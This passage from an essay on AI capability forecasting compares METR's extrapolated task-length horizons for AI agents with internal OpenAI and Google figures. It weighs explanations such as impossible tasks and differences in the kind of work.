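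The gap is large even inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from work at OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the extrapolated 80% horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. Naam's figures imply that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about 12 minutes at OpenAI, or 9 at Google. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 1.2 to 2.7 years. Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than that between June and October.

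However, an 80% horizon may exaggerate the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also completed 46% of research tasks that would take two to four hours. Their 50% horizon must then be at least ten times their 80% horizon, whereas METR usually finds a ratio of four to six. One explanation, which critics raised with Naam, is that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody could do 15% of them, for example because data is missing, an agent would need to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like METR's, that alone would make its 80% horizon about five times shorter. This would explain part of a 33-fold gap but leave a factor of six or seven unexplained.

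Success also varied a lot with the kind of work. The same agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks for the systems that run finished models. Greenblatt also estimates that horizons are 40 to 60 times longer on easily checked software projects than on ordinary work at AI companies. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap is about two years of progress. Extrapolating from the wrong kind of work could therefore throw a forecast off as much as misjudging how well long projects split.
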